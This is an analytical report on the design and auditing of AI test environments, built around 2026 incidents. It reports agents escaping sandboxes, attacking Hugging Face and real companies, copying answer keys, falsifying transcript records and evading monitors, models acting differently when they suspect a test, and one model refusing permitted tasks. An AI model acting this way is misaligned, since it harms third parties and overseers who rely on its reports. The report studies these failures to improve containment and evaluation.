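All of these bodies rely on employees to tell them about problems. The two employees in the New York Times report say their warning to executives led to no extra security measures. People who get that response may not raise their next concern.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In their letter to the company's oversight bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*), they warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the rules allow. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. All three say that OpenAI had encouraged open disagreement and work with outside experts until the dismissals.

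The letter comes from people who are in a dispute with their former employer and who acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. It can't show how many colleagues are afraid. But the concern is relevant to the new stopping rules, because an engineer who is unsure which actions could get them fired may hesitate to halt an expensive run or ask an outside expert about an alert. Clear written permission to pause a test would protect people better than a general promise that they may raise concerns.

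Safety drills can also help, because they test whether staff know whom to call and can find every copy of a model. OpenAI had trouble with both in July 2026. In April 2025, it had given drills a lower priority and put more effort into continuously attacking its own safeguards, which may well reveal more software flaws.

### Getting used to warning signs

NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 despite known problems with the rubber seals in its booster rockets. A seal failed and all seven crew members died. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights. Engineers examined the damage each time and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return made that judgment look sound. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept something they would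 once have treated as a warning.

Vaughan thought that most people had followed the rules, but that pressure to launch had become so ordinary that it shaped what seemed reasonable. She did not think managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to meet a schedule. The book also describes "structural secrecy", where dividing an organisation into departments keeps information from those who need it, even though nobody is hiding it.

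AISI's case fits the first idea best, because its staff kept an arrangement that had apparently caused no serious trouble with weaker models. Each uneventful test was evidence that those models were safe in that environment, but it gave little information about Mythos 5.

The evidence on OpenAI is mixed. Booth's anonymous source described a pattern of repairing each gap and carrying on, which resembles what NASA did with the seals. Misbehaving agents were also a familiar problem across the industry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's May 2026 risk report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes. Staff who know of many such cases may stop finding them alarming.

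OpenAI did not, however, accept every escape as normal. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had shut down another internal deployment after a model escaped its sandbox. To find out whether staff had become used to the warning signs by 27 June, an investigator would need the earlier alerts and the reasons for closing them. If similar alerts had once led to long discussions and later to a quick note, Vaughan's explanation would be convincing. If the June alert was the first of its kind, inexperience would be more likely.

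Structural secrecy better explains OpenAI's failure, because the leaders who needed to know about the message board never learned of it. This can happen without anyone concealing anything.

Vaughan's account doesn't fit Irregular's open connection. People can get used to a warning only if they have seen it, and both Irregular and Anthropic say they did not know about the connection. Anthropic's training teams acted on problems instead of normalising them when they discarded three days of work in February and froze changes in April. The account fits better with the reviewers who dismissed correct flags, since a person who sees many false alarms may start to expect the next one to be false.

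### Internal audit

An internal audit team checks whether an organisation's controls work as its managers believe. To stay independent, it usually reports to the board or a board committee and doesn't run the activities it examines. An ordinary reviewer might check a particular sandbox before a test, while an auditor would choose a sample of past tests, find out whether anyone had checked the sandboxes, and retest the controls.

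This would probably have worked well for the open connection in Irregular's tests. An auditor could have asked for proof that the machines were offline and found none, or tried to reach an outside website from one of them. But Anthropic would have needed the right to inspect its contractor's environment. An auditor with access only to Anthropic's own systems would have missed the problem, as the 150 engineers did.

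AISI's open internet access was a known exception to its usual practice. Auditors commonly look for exceptions and ask who approved them, when, and on what evidence. An audit could have prompted a new decision about the access before the institute tested Mythos 5. That decision might have been another approval if the auditor knew less about the model's abilities than the people who wanted the access.

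At OpenAI, an auditor comparing the list of evaluations with the list of monitored systems could have found that many evaluations had no chain-of-thought monitoring. Finding the unknown flaws in the package store would have taken different skills, and an audit would not have sped up the response on 19 July.

OpenAI already used outside assessments. The *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a system, and certification to recognised security standards. But it describes the security programme as protecting critical assets such as model weights, training data and customer data. Its examples don't include other companies' servers, which were the ones at risk in July. A company can pass an audit of how well it protects its own assets while its tests endanger other people.

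Auditors also work slowly compared with AI development. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months. Agents first used the package store to reach the internet on 26 May and took data from Hugging Face on 11 July, less than seven weeks later. A yearly audit could have caught the problem in that time only if it happened to fall between those dates.

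## Why is realism hard to pay for and hard to combine with containment?

An auditor can confirm that a sandbox is closed, but a closed sandbox may be a poor imitation of the world. An agent inside one can't go online to read documentation, download tools or search for leaked passwords, as a human attacker would, so its score may understate what it could do with an ordinary internet connection. But that connection would also let the agent reach people who have nothing to do with the test.

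Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer gives its cyber tests open internet access by default. But AISI can't disconnect all its evaluations, because many need outside services that it doesn't control, such as code repositories and third-party tools.

Open access can also make a score less accurate. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports 60 attempts at programming tasks with the network open and each project's history left in place. The pass rate rose from 50% in the sealed environment to 65%, or 39 successes, but 19 of those successes used a shortcut. Most of these copied the official fix from the project's history, and some downloaded source code from the internet.

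Removing the 19 successes that involved cheating leaves 20 clean ones, or 33% of attempts, which is well below the sealed score. This is probably because an agent that finds the answer doesn't need to work it out, even if it could. A tester therefore can't always repair a result by deleting the runs in which the agent cheated. A smaller model took the shortcuts much less often, so the problem may grow as models improve.

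### Four ways to connect a test to the world

A tester can choose something between a sealed network and the open internet. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Option | Cost | Realism | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed network | Staff must install every tool in advance | Low if the task needs outside information | The agent fails because it lacks a tool |
| Recorded copies of sites | High at first, and the copies go out of date | Good for reading, poor for anything that must reply | The agent notices gaps in the copy |
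| Approved destinations | Someone must review the list for each test | Good if the list covers what the task needs | An approved site holds the answers or lets the agent post |
| Open access with live monitoring | Cheap to build, expensive to watch | Highest | The agent does harm before anyone stops it |

Recorded copies work well when the agent only has to read. *FutureSim* (2026) tests how well agents forecast world events, using an archive of news articles instead of live search. The archive keeps the agent off the internet, and the software hides the answers by releasing only articles dated up to the simulated day. A cyber test is harder to record because the agent needs systems that respond to whatever it tries.

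OpenAI had a looser version of this arrangement, a web cache that gave some research jobs internet content under central controls. In May 2026, agents in one job used the cache to create a repository on the real Hugging Face site, which they couldn't have done through an archive saved in advance because it wouldn't forward requests.

A list of approved destinations is easiest to check when it is very short. The agents in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) played puzzle games and could connect only to the service that ran the language model. The researchers also gave each game a random name so that an agent couldn't look it up or recall it from training. They call these measures engineering controls and offer no formal guarantee. A cyber test usually needs a longer list, and Frontier Security's trouble with GitHub shows how one useful site can spoil the result.

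Open access depends on the monitor, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI asked models to try to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, which suggests that monitoring works best when the sandbox is also hard to escape.

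Reading the model's reasoning can also make a monitor less effective. When Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the run in which Mythos 5 published malicious software, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The rate was this low because the model kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but it built them after the incidents.

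*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that a test environment must be more secure than the target inside it, since an agent that can break the target may also break the environment. This makes realism more expensive, because a tester who replaces an easy target with a well-defended one must also make the environment more secure.

### Ability and behaviour need different kinds of realism

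A test of ability has to be as difficult as the real task, with the defences an attacker would face and the tools and time they would have. Whether the model thinks the task is real matters less, because a model that knows it is being tested can still show what it can do. The main exception is a model that deliberately underperforms, which O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* calls sandbagging. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), success on a task proves that the model has at least that much ability, though it's unclear how far the ability carries over to other settings.

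A test of behaviour is meant to show what a model will do when it has the chance to misbehave, which AISI calls "a significantly harder scientific problem". The results depend heavily on the model's view of its situation, its instructions and the software around it. The people and companies in the test can be fictional, but the model should have good reason to think they are real.

Testing ability and behaviour separately eases the conflict between realism and containment. An ability test can use real tools and strong defences without giving agents a way to reach real people, while a behaviour test can use simulated people on a closed network. For example, AISI could have supplied many of the tools its agents needed in July from local copies or a short list of permitted sites. It is now building finer network controls into its cyber ranges to keep as much realism as it can.

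But an ability test can end up producing evidence about behaviour, as the tests of summer 2026 did. It is hard to know how far that evidence applies to the same models in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's 100-fold difference

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test and found that ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software make attacks on infrastructure much rarer. It reported that the tendency to attack "can drop over 100x", where "can" suggests this was the largest drop, not the average. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates or say how much the instructions and the software each contributed.

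The result is a fair reason not to treat the attack as a forecast of what ChatGPT will do for an ordinary customer. OpenAI's products also have an automatic review system, which flagged many of the dangerous actions when the company ran it on some of the July transcripts.

The 100-fold drop doesn't excuse the weak containment. OpenAI had chosen to remove these protections for the test, so the environment needed to be stronger to make up for them. A drop that large can also leave a serious risk when a company runs many agents. If 2% of 30,000 agents attacked the infrastructure, there would be 600 attackers. Cutting the rate to 0.02% would leave six, and one might be enough if it could share what it found.

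The result also does not cover every customer, because some businesses write their own instructions and build their own software around OpenAI's models. OpenAI measured the drop in a test, and the models may have behaved differently because they recognised that they were being tested.

### When a model suspects a test

Test awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. In AISI's April 2026 study of what an agent could learn inside a sandbox, the agent worked out from the nature of the job and what it already knew about AISI's work that it was in an evaluation. Hiding the operator's name would have removed only some of the clues.

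*Evasive Intelligence* (2026) compares an AI agent that detects testing to malware that behaves well when it detects an analyst's sandbox. An agent might notice leftover test files, monitoring programs or an odd clock, or it might use a network connection to check its surroundings against the outside world. Richer environments are more realistic, but they also give the agent more to inspect.

The problem predates the newest models. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal activity of Llama 3.3, a model from Meta. Simple classifiers using this activity could separate test prompts from real ones, and they correctly identified existing safety tests as tests. The model therefore held information about the difference, whether or not its answers mentioned it.

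Models now often mention that they might be in a test. In 96% of runs in AISI's pre-release testing, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, looking inside the model for signs that test awareness shaped a choice. Mythos 5.2 showed such signs in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

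The 96% figure needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary work, which the news report doesn't give. If Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 90% of its ordinary work, the figure would be little evidence that it could tell tests from real use. If it did so in only 5%, it would be recognising tests very well.

Test awareness can badly distort an estimate of behaviour. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, and let r₁ and r₂ be its rates of misbehaviour with and without that suspicion. The tester observes

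a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs (a), never misbehaves in those runs (r₁ = 0) and misbehaves in 5% of the others (r₂). In 1,000 runs, the tester would expect to see two cases of misbehaviour, a rate of 0.2%. If the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, its real rate would be 5%, or 25 times higher. Only the 40 runs in which the model didn't suspect a test would provide information about that rate, and there would be about a 13% chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all.

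The numbers are invented, but the direction has some support. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes experiments that directly changed a model's awareness of being evaluated. Suppressing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding it made such behaviour less common.

Suspecting that a test is fake can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic recreated the summer's hacking incidents in simulation, with an automated auditor trying to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as at least partly fake in its reasoning. A model may behave cautiously if it thinks someone is judging its character, and recklessly if it thinks it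 is playing a game with no victims. The same suspicion could therefore make a model look safer than it is in one test and more dangerous than it is in another.

It would be a mistake to dismiss bad behaviour because the model may believe it is in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the record of a real incident to make the internet look more obviously real, Mythos 5 carried on much as before until the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) found that the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper advises testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation.

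Test awareness also makes progress harder to judge. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Counting harmful actions can't settle this if the models recognise the test. Cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 does little to estimate how much awareness changes the model's behaviour. Experiments like those Hobbhahn describes could provide that estimate.

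### Who gains from a realistic test

After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while several teams, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, worked on network controls, live monitoring and test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most evaluation activity about two months later, after only the first phase of the work. A commercial tester would need enough revenue to cover such a gap, and the rapidly rising cost of computing already strains testers' budgets.

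The work also has to be repeated. Recorded websites go out of date, and software companies fix the flaws that cyber tasks depend on. An unchanged environment can also become less realistic, because a newer model may detect signs of a simulation that an older one missed. Like sandbox checks, this work brings little credit because readers usually see only the score.

Artificial tests can also be attractive because they may produce reassuring results. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on tasks that taught it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The second did not, and it was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. In Anthropic's tests, the second version behaved slightly worse, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found the second version much easier to use,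 so Anthropic chose it.

Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the boundary tasks was a mistake. Its pre-release tests gave no warning of how severely the model could misbehave. There is no sign that Anthropic kept the tests artificial on purpose, and it had other reasons to drop the boundary tasks, including weak evidence that they made the model lazy. But the risk of dropping them was harder to see than the commercial benefit, partly because the tests didn't resemble the situation in which the model would fail.

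Anthropic's later conduct is evidence that companies do not always avoid bad news. It built the harsher simulations itself, published the 82% figure and made the scenarios standard in its pre-release testing. But it did this after a public incident, when a reassuring result from the old tests would have convinced few people.

Organisations can also have the opposite incentive, to make a model look powerful. A developer selling a security product might prefer to publish its model's ExploitGym score with standard software defences turned off, while one that wanted to avoid strict safeguards might prefer the much lower score with them on. An outside tester looking for attention would probably choose the higher score too. Open internet access can also make a model look more capable, as the inflated pass rate in *Arctic-SWE* shows. So commercial pressure doesn't always favour the cheaper or less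 realistic test, and readers need to know which result would have suited the organisation that chose the conditions.

### Building tests from real use

Developers can make a test more convincing by basing it on a real incident. Anthropic replayed the transcripts of its incidents up to the moment before a harmful action, then let different models choose the next step. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed about 85% of the time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5. The clues in the replay are real, and it is safe because nothing reaches the internet. But each model starts from decisions already made in the transcript and takes only one turn, so the result doesn't show whether it would have got into that position by itself.

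Another approach is to build a full simulation and then score how real it looks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models acting as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety work. It also tested whether the models could distinguish the simulated coding runs from records of real work done with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. None of the four models could do so reliably. On an equal mix of real and simulated runs, guessing would be right half the time, so a score close to 50% suggests a convincing simulation.

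The score applies only to the models and the kind of work in the comparison. The study included Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which are much older than Mythos 5.2, and coding records are easier to imitate than a conversation with a suspicious stranger. A model wrote the human messages in Anthropic's own simulations, and Anthropic acknowledges that they can read that way. Testers would need to repeat the comparison for every new model, and outside testers would need real usage records, which developers hold and may not be free to share because of customer privacy.

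A developer can also monitor its models while they do real work. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that OpenAI does this alongside its fixed tests. This avoids the need for a convincing simulation, but any harm the models cause is real, and monitoring can change what they reveal. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them a monitor was watching.

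## How can the quality of a test environment be judged?

A published score rarely comes with proof that the machines were offline, that the tasks had solutions or that anyone read the transcripts. To judge the test environment, an assessor needs the records testers made before, during and after the evaluation, and needs to know how much each record can prove.

The rules for outside testers that Anthropic published on 31 August 2026 are a good starting point because they are specific and respond to known failures. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the rules, and says it follows them itself. They apply when the tester uses its own sandbox, agents or testing software.

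The rules cover the first five steps in this table but not the last two, probably because the rules are mainly meant to prevent harm rather than to make scores accurate. They also don't list the records a tester has to keep, so the middle column goes further than Anthropic does.

| Step | Evidence that testers did it | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify the network limits before each evaluation | A dated log of failed attempts to reach outside addresses from the agent's machine | An indirect route through a permitted service |
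| 2. Test the isolation under supervision | The model used, the number and length of its escape attempts, and who supervised | A weakness that appears only after many more attempts |
| 3. Confirm that each task has a solution | A reference solution that works in the finished environment | A task that breaks during the run |
| 4. State the scope as instructions | The exact prompt | An agent that understands the limits and ignores them |
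| 5. Monitor live | A drill with a staged violation, and the time it took to stop the run | Behaviour that looks normal for the task |
| 6. Read the transcripts | The share read, the method of selection, and the number of planted problems found | Problems that leave no clear trace |
| 7. Check the scoring | A comparison with human judgements, for failed runs as well as successes | Errors of a kind missing from the sample |

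### Network limits and isolation

By default, Anthropic wants the sandbox to have only one outside connection, to the service that runs the model. The keys to that service stay outside the sandbox. If an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic works with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted limits.

Testers have to verify the setup before every evaluation because a sandbox that was closed last month may be open today. OpenAI notes that gaps often appear when several apparently unrelated changes combine over days or weeks.

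A simple connection check would probably have exposed Irregular's mistake, but OpenAI's environment could have passed it, because the agents got out through a permitted service. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of every service the agent can reach, then find out what each one can reach. OpenAI is now adding automated probes that regularly test its controls, and decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them.

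In the second step, the model under test looks for weaknesses in its own sandbox. It first studies the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. It works under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. The same model is used because a weaker one might miss weaknesses that the tested model would find.

Anthropic recommends doing this at length, since some evaluations involve thousands of runs. Suppose the model makes n separate attempts and never escapes. The highest escape rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

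(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

An escape test is a good way to find weaknesses in a test environment, but it can't easily prove that there are none. After 300 attempts without an escape, the true escape rate could still be 1%, which would produce about 100 escapes in an evaluation with 10,000 runs. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without an escape, more than many evaluations contain.

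It also reveals little about agents that work together. METR found that OpenAI's agents jointly reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. If an evaluation will run many agents at once on shared services, the escape test should too.

### Tasks with no solution

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues warned that some ExploitGym tasks might be impossible, because an attacker can't turn every software flaw into a working attack. They did not have a solution for every task. According to METR, Wang and colleagues estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw.

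OpenAI examined this warning when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. No model had correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), despite many attempts. Yet these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

To compare the two groups, let D be the number of tasks discussed. The share of unsolved tasks that appeared on the board was 0.93D / 198, and the share of the other tasks was 0.07D / 700. Dividing the first by the second gives

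(0.93D / 198) ÷ (0.07D / 700) ≈ 47.

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board. D cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on the number of tasks discussed, which OpenAI hasn't published. Because the share is rounded, the ratio could be as low as 44 (if the true share were 92.5%) or as high as 51 (if it were 93.5%). Since there were only 198 unsolved tasks, the agents can have discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

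The association is very strong, but it doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the agents to misbehave. Unsolved tasks are also hard, so agents tend to work on them for longer, and a long run gives an agent more chances to find the board even if its task is possible. A better model may also be able to solve some of the 198, so the figures can't separate the effect of impossible tasks from the effect of very difficult ones.

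METR found further evidence of a causal link when it studied the agents' reasoning and concluded that impossible tasks drove them to look widely for ways to cheat. Researchers could measure the effect directly by giving identical agents the same budget and a sealed environment, assigning half of them a broken task and half a repaired version, and comparing how often each group probed its surroundings.

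The number 198 is also a reason to question OpenAI's scoring. If 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, that is 269 to 359 tasks, and OpenAI's models would have received credit for at least 71 that nobody can solve as intended. They may have exploited a different flaw, since OpenAI's internal version did not check how an agent had obtained the flag. The estimate of 30–40% could also be too high. In the published study, which included the check, all the models together solved only 239 tasks.

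Impossible tasks also lower the scores. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all 898 tasks, but would be 25–29% of the possible ones if the estimate is right. The 17% figure would then underestimate the model's success rate on real, exploitable flaws.

Testers can best prove that a task is possible by running a reference solution in the finished environment. The hardest tasks may not have one. Wang and colleagues point out that this has an advantage, because the answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. A tester could reasonably keep such tasks to measure the strongest models, but should label them and contain them more tightly.

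Even a task with a known solution can become impossible during a run. In the January attack, Anthropic found that the early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. The model tried to abort the task, but the abort command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's testing software. The model tried to give up seven more times. An assessor should therefore check that an agent has a working way to report that it can't finish.

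### Instructions and live monitoring

Under Anthropic's rules, every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. It should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, but the claim of no access becomes false and may lead the agent to treat real websites as part of a simulation.

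Some experimental evidence supports this advice. Anthropic replayed the incident in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company and varied what the model saw. In the original version, the model acted against the company's site in about 69% of replays. A notice on the site prohibiting access cut this to about 23%, and nearly all of these involved only reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, so permission seems to have affected this model's behaviour more than whether its target was real.

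Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it had read. It stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, and it never stopped without one. A prompt at the start of a 34-hour run may therefore become much less effective as the run goes on. However, Anthropic inserted these reminders close to harmful actions, when the model was already committed to its plan. A clear limit from the beginning might have worked better.

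Live monitoring is needed to catch agents that ignore their instructions. Anthropic asks testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic using software that has been given the scope of the exercise. If a run goes out of scope, the software should alert a person and end the run.

A monitor can block most of a model's actions in one incident and few in another. Anthropic tested the filter that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product on three of the summer's incidents. The filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the unreleased research model's. Anthropic thinks this may be because the research model's run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the filter's instructions allowed. A monitor for a hacking test has to permit attacks on the simulated target and stop attacks on everything else, and the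 two can look almost the same.

The existence of a monitor is weak evidence of a test environment's quality. A tester can produce better evidence with a drill, in which a scripted agent contacts a forbidden address that the tester owns. The tester then records when the alert arrived, who responded and when the run stopped. An unannounced drill on a Sunday night would be more informative than one during working hours, because long evaluations continue when most staff are at home.

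### Why the incident rates aren't comparable

Rates of misbehaviour seem like a natural way to compare environments. In its first search, Anthropic found 6 affected runs among 141,006, or about 0.0043%. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%.

With only 122 runs, AISI's figure is uncertain. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

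Here p is the observed rate (0.082), n is the number of runs (122), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%.

Even the bottom of that range is about 1,000 times Anthropic's rate. But the two organisations counted different things:

| | Anthropic's first search | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Runs included | Those in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet | All runs of one evaluation with open internet access |
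| What counted | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | Any action outside the test's limits, successful or not |
| Instructions | The model was offline | No ban on using the open internet |
| Method | AI-assisted search of a very large set | Automated scans and expert analysis of a small set |

The first row could account for much of the gap. Anthropic hasn't said how many of its 141,006 runs had a live connection. If only 2,000 did, the rate among those runs would be 0.3%, about 70 times the rate calculated from the published figures.

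AISI's interval is also narrower than it should be. The formula assumes the runs are independent, but one agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and reused. Misbehaviour in one run could therefore make misbehaviour more likely in later runs.

The overall rate also depends on which models are tested and how often. Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 affected runs, so if AISI had tested it less often, the overall rate would have been lower without the environment being any safer.

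### What a search of old transcripts can prove

After its first search missed the January attack, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. Anthropic found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

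The result makes it less likely that many similar incidents remain hidden. But Anthropic hasn't published how often the search would miss a real one, and misses can occur at either stage. If the first stage caught 90% of incidents and the second caught 80% of those that reached it, the whole search would find

0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

Such a search would miss more than a quarter of all incidents but would still find all four known ones about 27% of the time. The real search was more likely to find those four than other incidents, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search.

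Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts could not rule out missed incidents. By the 3/n rule, finding none in 3,000 transcripts would still be consistent with an incident rate of 0.1%, or about 470,000 incidents in the remaining 472 million. A better method is to plant invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. This works only if the invented incidents resemble any real ones.

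METR tested its own evidence in a similar way during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR chose random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It found the transcripts for only 3 of 15 messages about the attack, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found 6. OpenAI later provided a much larger set, and METR estimates that the agents in it wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

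METR could find the gap because the message board was a separate record of what the agents had done. Other testers can use network logs in the same way. An assessor would pick outside connections at random from the log, then check whether the transcript search had flagged the runs that made them.

A separate record also helps when a transcript is wrong. METR found that at least 7% of the transcripts it examined, which OpenAI had supplied, contained a falsified record of an action, though all the cases it found were small trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Neither report reconciles the two statements. An assessor would want network records that the agent could not access before relying on either.

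AI reviewers are another source of error. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and so described malicious behaviour too favourably. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled the investigators. A report on a transcript search should therefore name the model that read the transcripts and explain how people checked its work.

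Reviewing transcripts thoroughly is expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits to analyse some 1,300 transcripts and the message board, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic covered would cost nearly $3 billion. METR's transcripts were unusually long, so the comparison is rough, but Anthropic must have reviewed each one far less thoroughly.

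The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could search on this scale. It adds that a company's duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about the incident. A company that searches less may therefore have less to report, which gives it a reason not to look hard. A low number of disclosed incidents is good news only if the company shows how it searched.

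### Checking the score

Checking how agents earned their points can change which model looks better and by how much. In the ExploitGym results from Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, a lead of 8%. After the researchers removed flags obtained through the wrong flaw, the counts fell to 157 and 120, and the lead grew to 31%.

The more accurate of the two AI judges made no mistakes in its trial on 58 transcripts, but by the 3/n rule its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. The two judges agreed on 294 of the 313 runs where the researchers used both.

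These checks covered only the runs in which an agent captured a flag. Failed runs need checking too, because an agent can fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. For example, Wang and colleagues found 36 tasks that GPT-5.4 refused to attempt on safety grounds. Its training led it to refuse even with the external filters off.

Other models gave up early. Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. The researchers read Opus 4.7's transcripts and found that it often stopped after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. The newer model may only have been less persistent, but a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that it was worse at hacking. A different prompt might have produced a higher score, and a developer who relied on the lower one could choose safeguards that were too weak.

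### Quality checklists for benchmarks

Researchers have tried to make such problems easier to spot by publishing checklists. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) sets out 46 good practices for designing, building, documenting and maintaining a benchmark. It also assesses 24 benchmarks and finds large differences in quality. Most didn't report the statistical significance of their results or make them easy to reproduce.

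The Agentic Benchmark Checklist followed in July 2025, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues. It is meant for tests in which an agent acts over many steps. Its two main criteria are that an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and that a passing score should mean the agent completed the task.

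Zhu and colleagues found that well-known benchmarks failed these requirements. In τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, the right response to some requests is to change nothing, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The researchers found that flaws in task design or scoring can distort a result by up to 100% in relative terms. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, reduced its overestimation of performance by 33%.

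Government testers have since added guidance, including CAISI's in January 2026 and the NAAIMES document in July. The field now has far more advice on obtaining a valid score than it had two years earlier.

Parts of this advice would have helped in summer 2026. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist includes checks for whether each task is solvable and whether the agent can get at the answers. The first check applies to ExploitGym's impossible tasks, and the second to the answer key that Kimi K3 found on GitHub. But both checklists are mainly about whether the score is right. A benchmark could do well on them even if its agents could attack strangers, as long as the attacks didn't affect the results.

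Checking a published benchmark against a checklist also tells us little about the version a company runs. OpenAI's internal copy of ExploitGym, for example, lacked the check on how agents obtained their flags. The benchmark's designers had publicly warned about impossible tasks two months before the attack. They would have deserved credit for this on any checklist, but the warning could protect people only if those running the test acted on it.

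To cover the organisation as well as the benchmark, an assessor could ask for four further records:

- the date when someone last reviewed each exception to the normal network rules, and that person's reasons for keeping it
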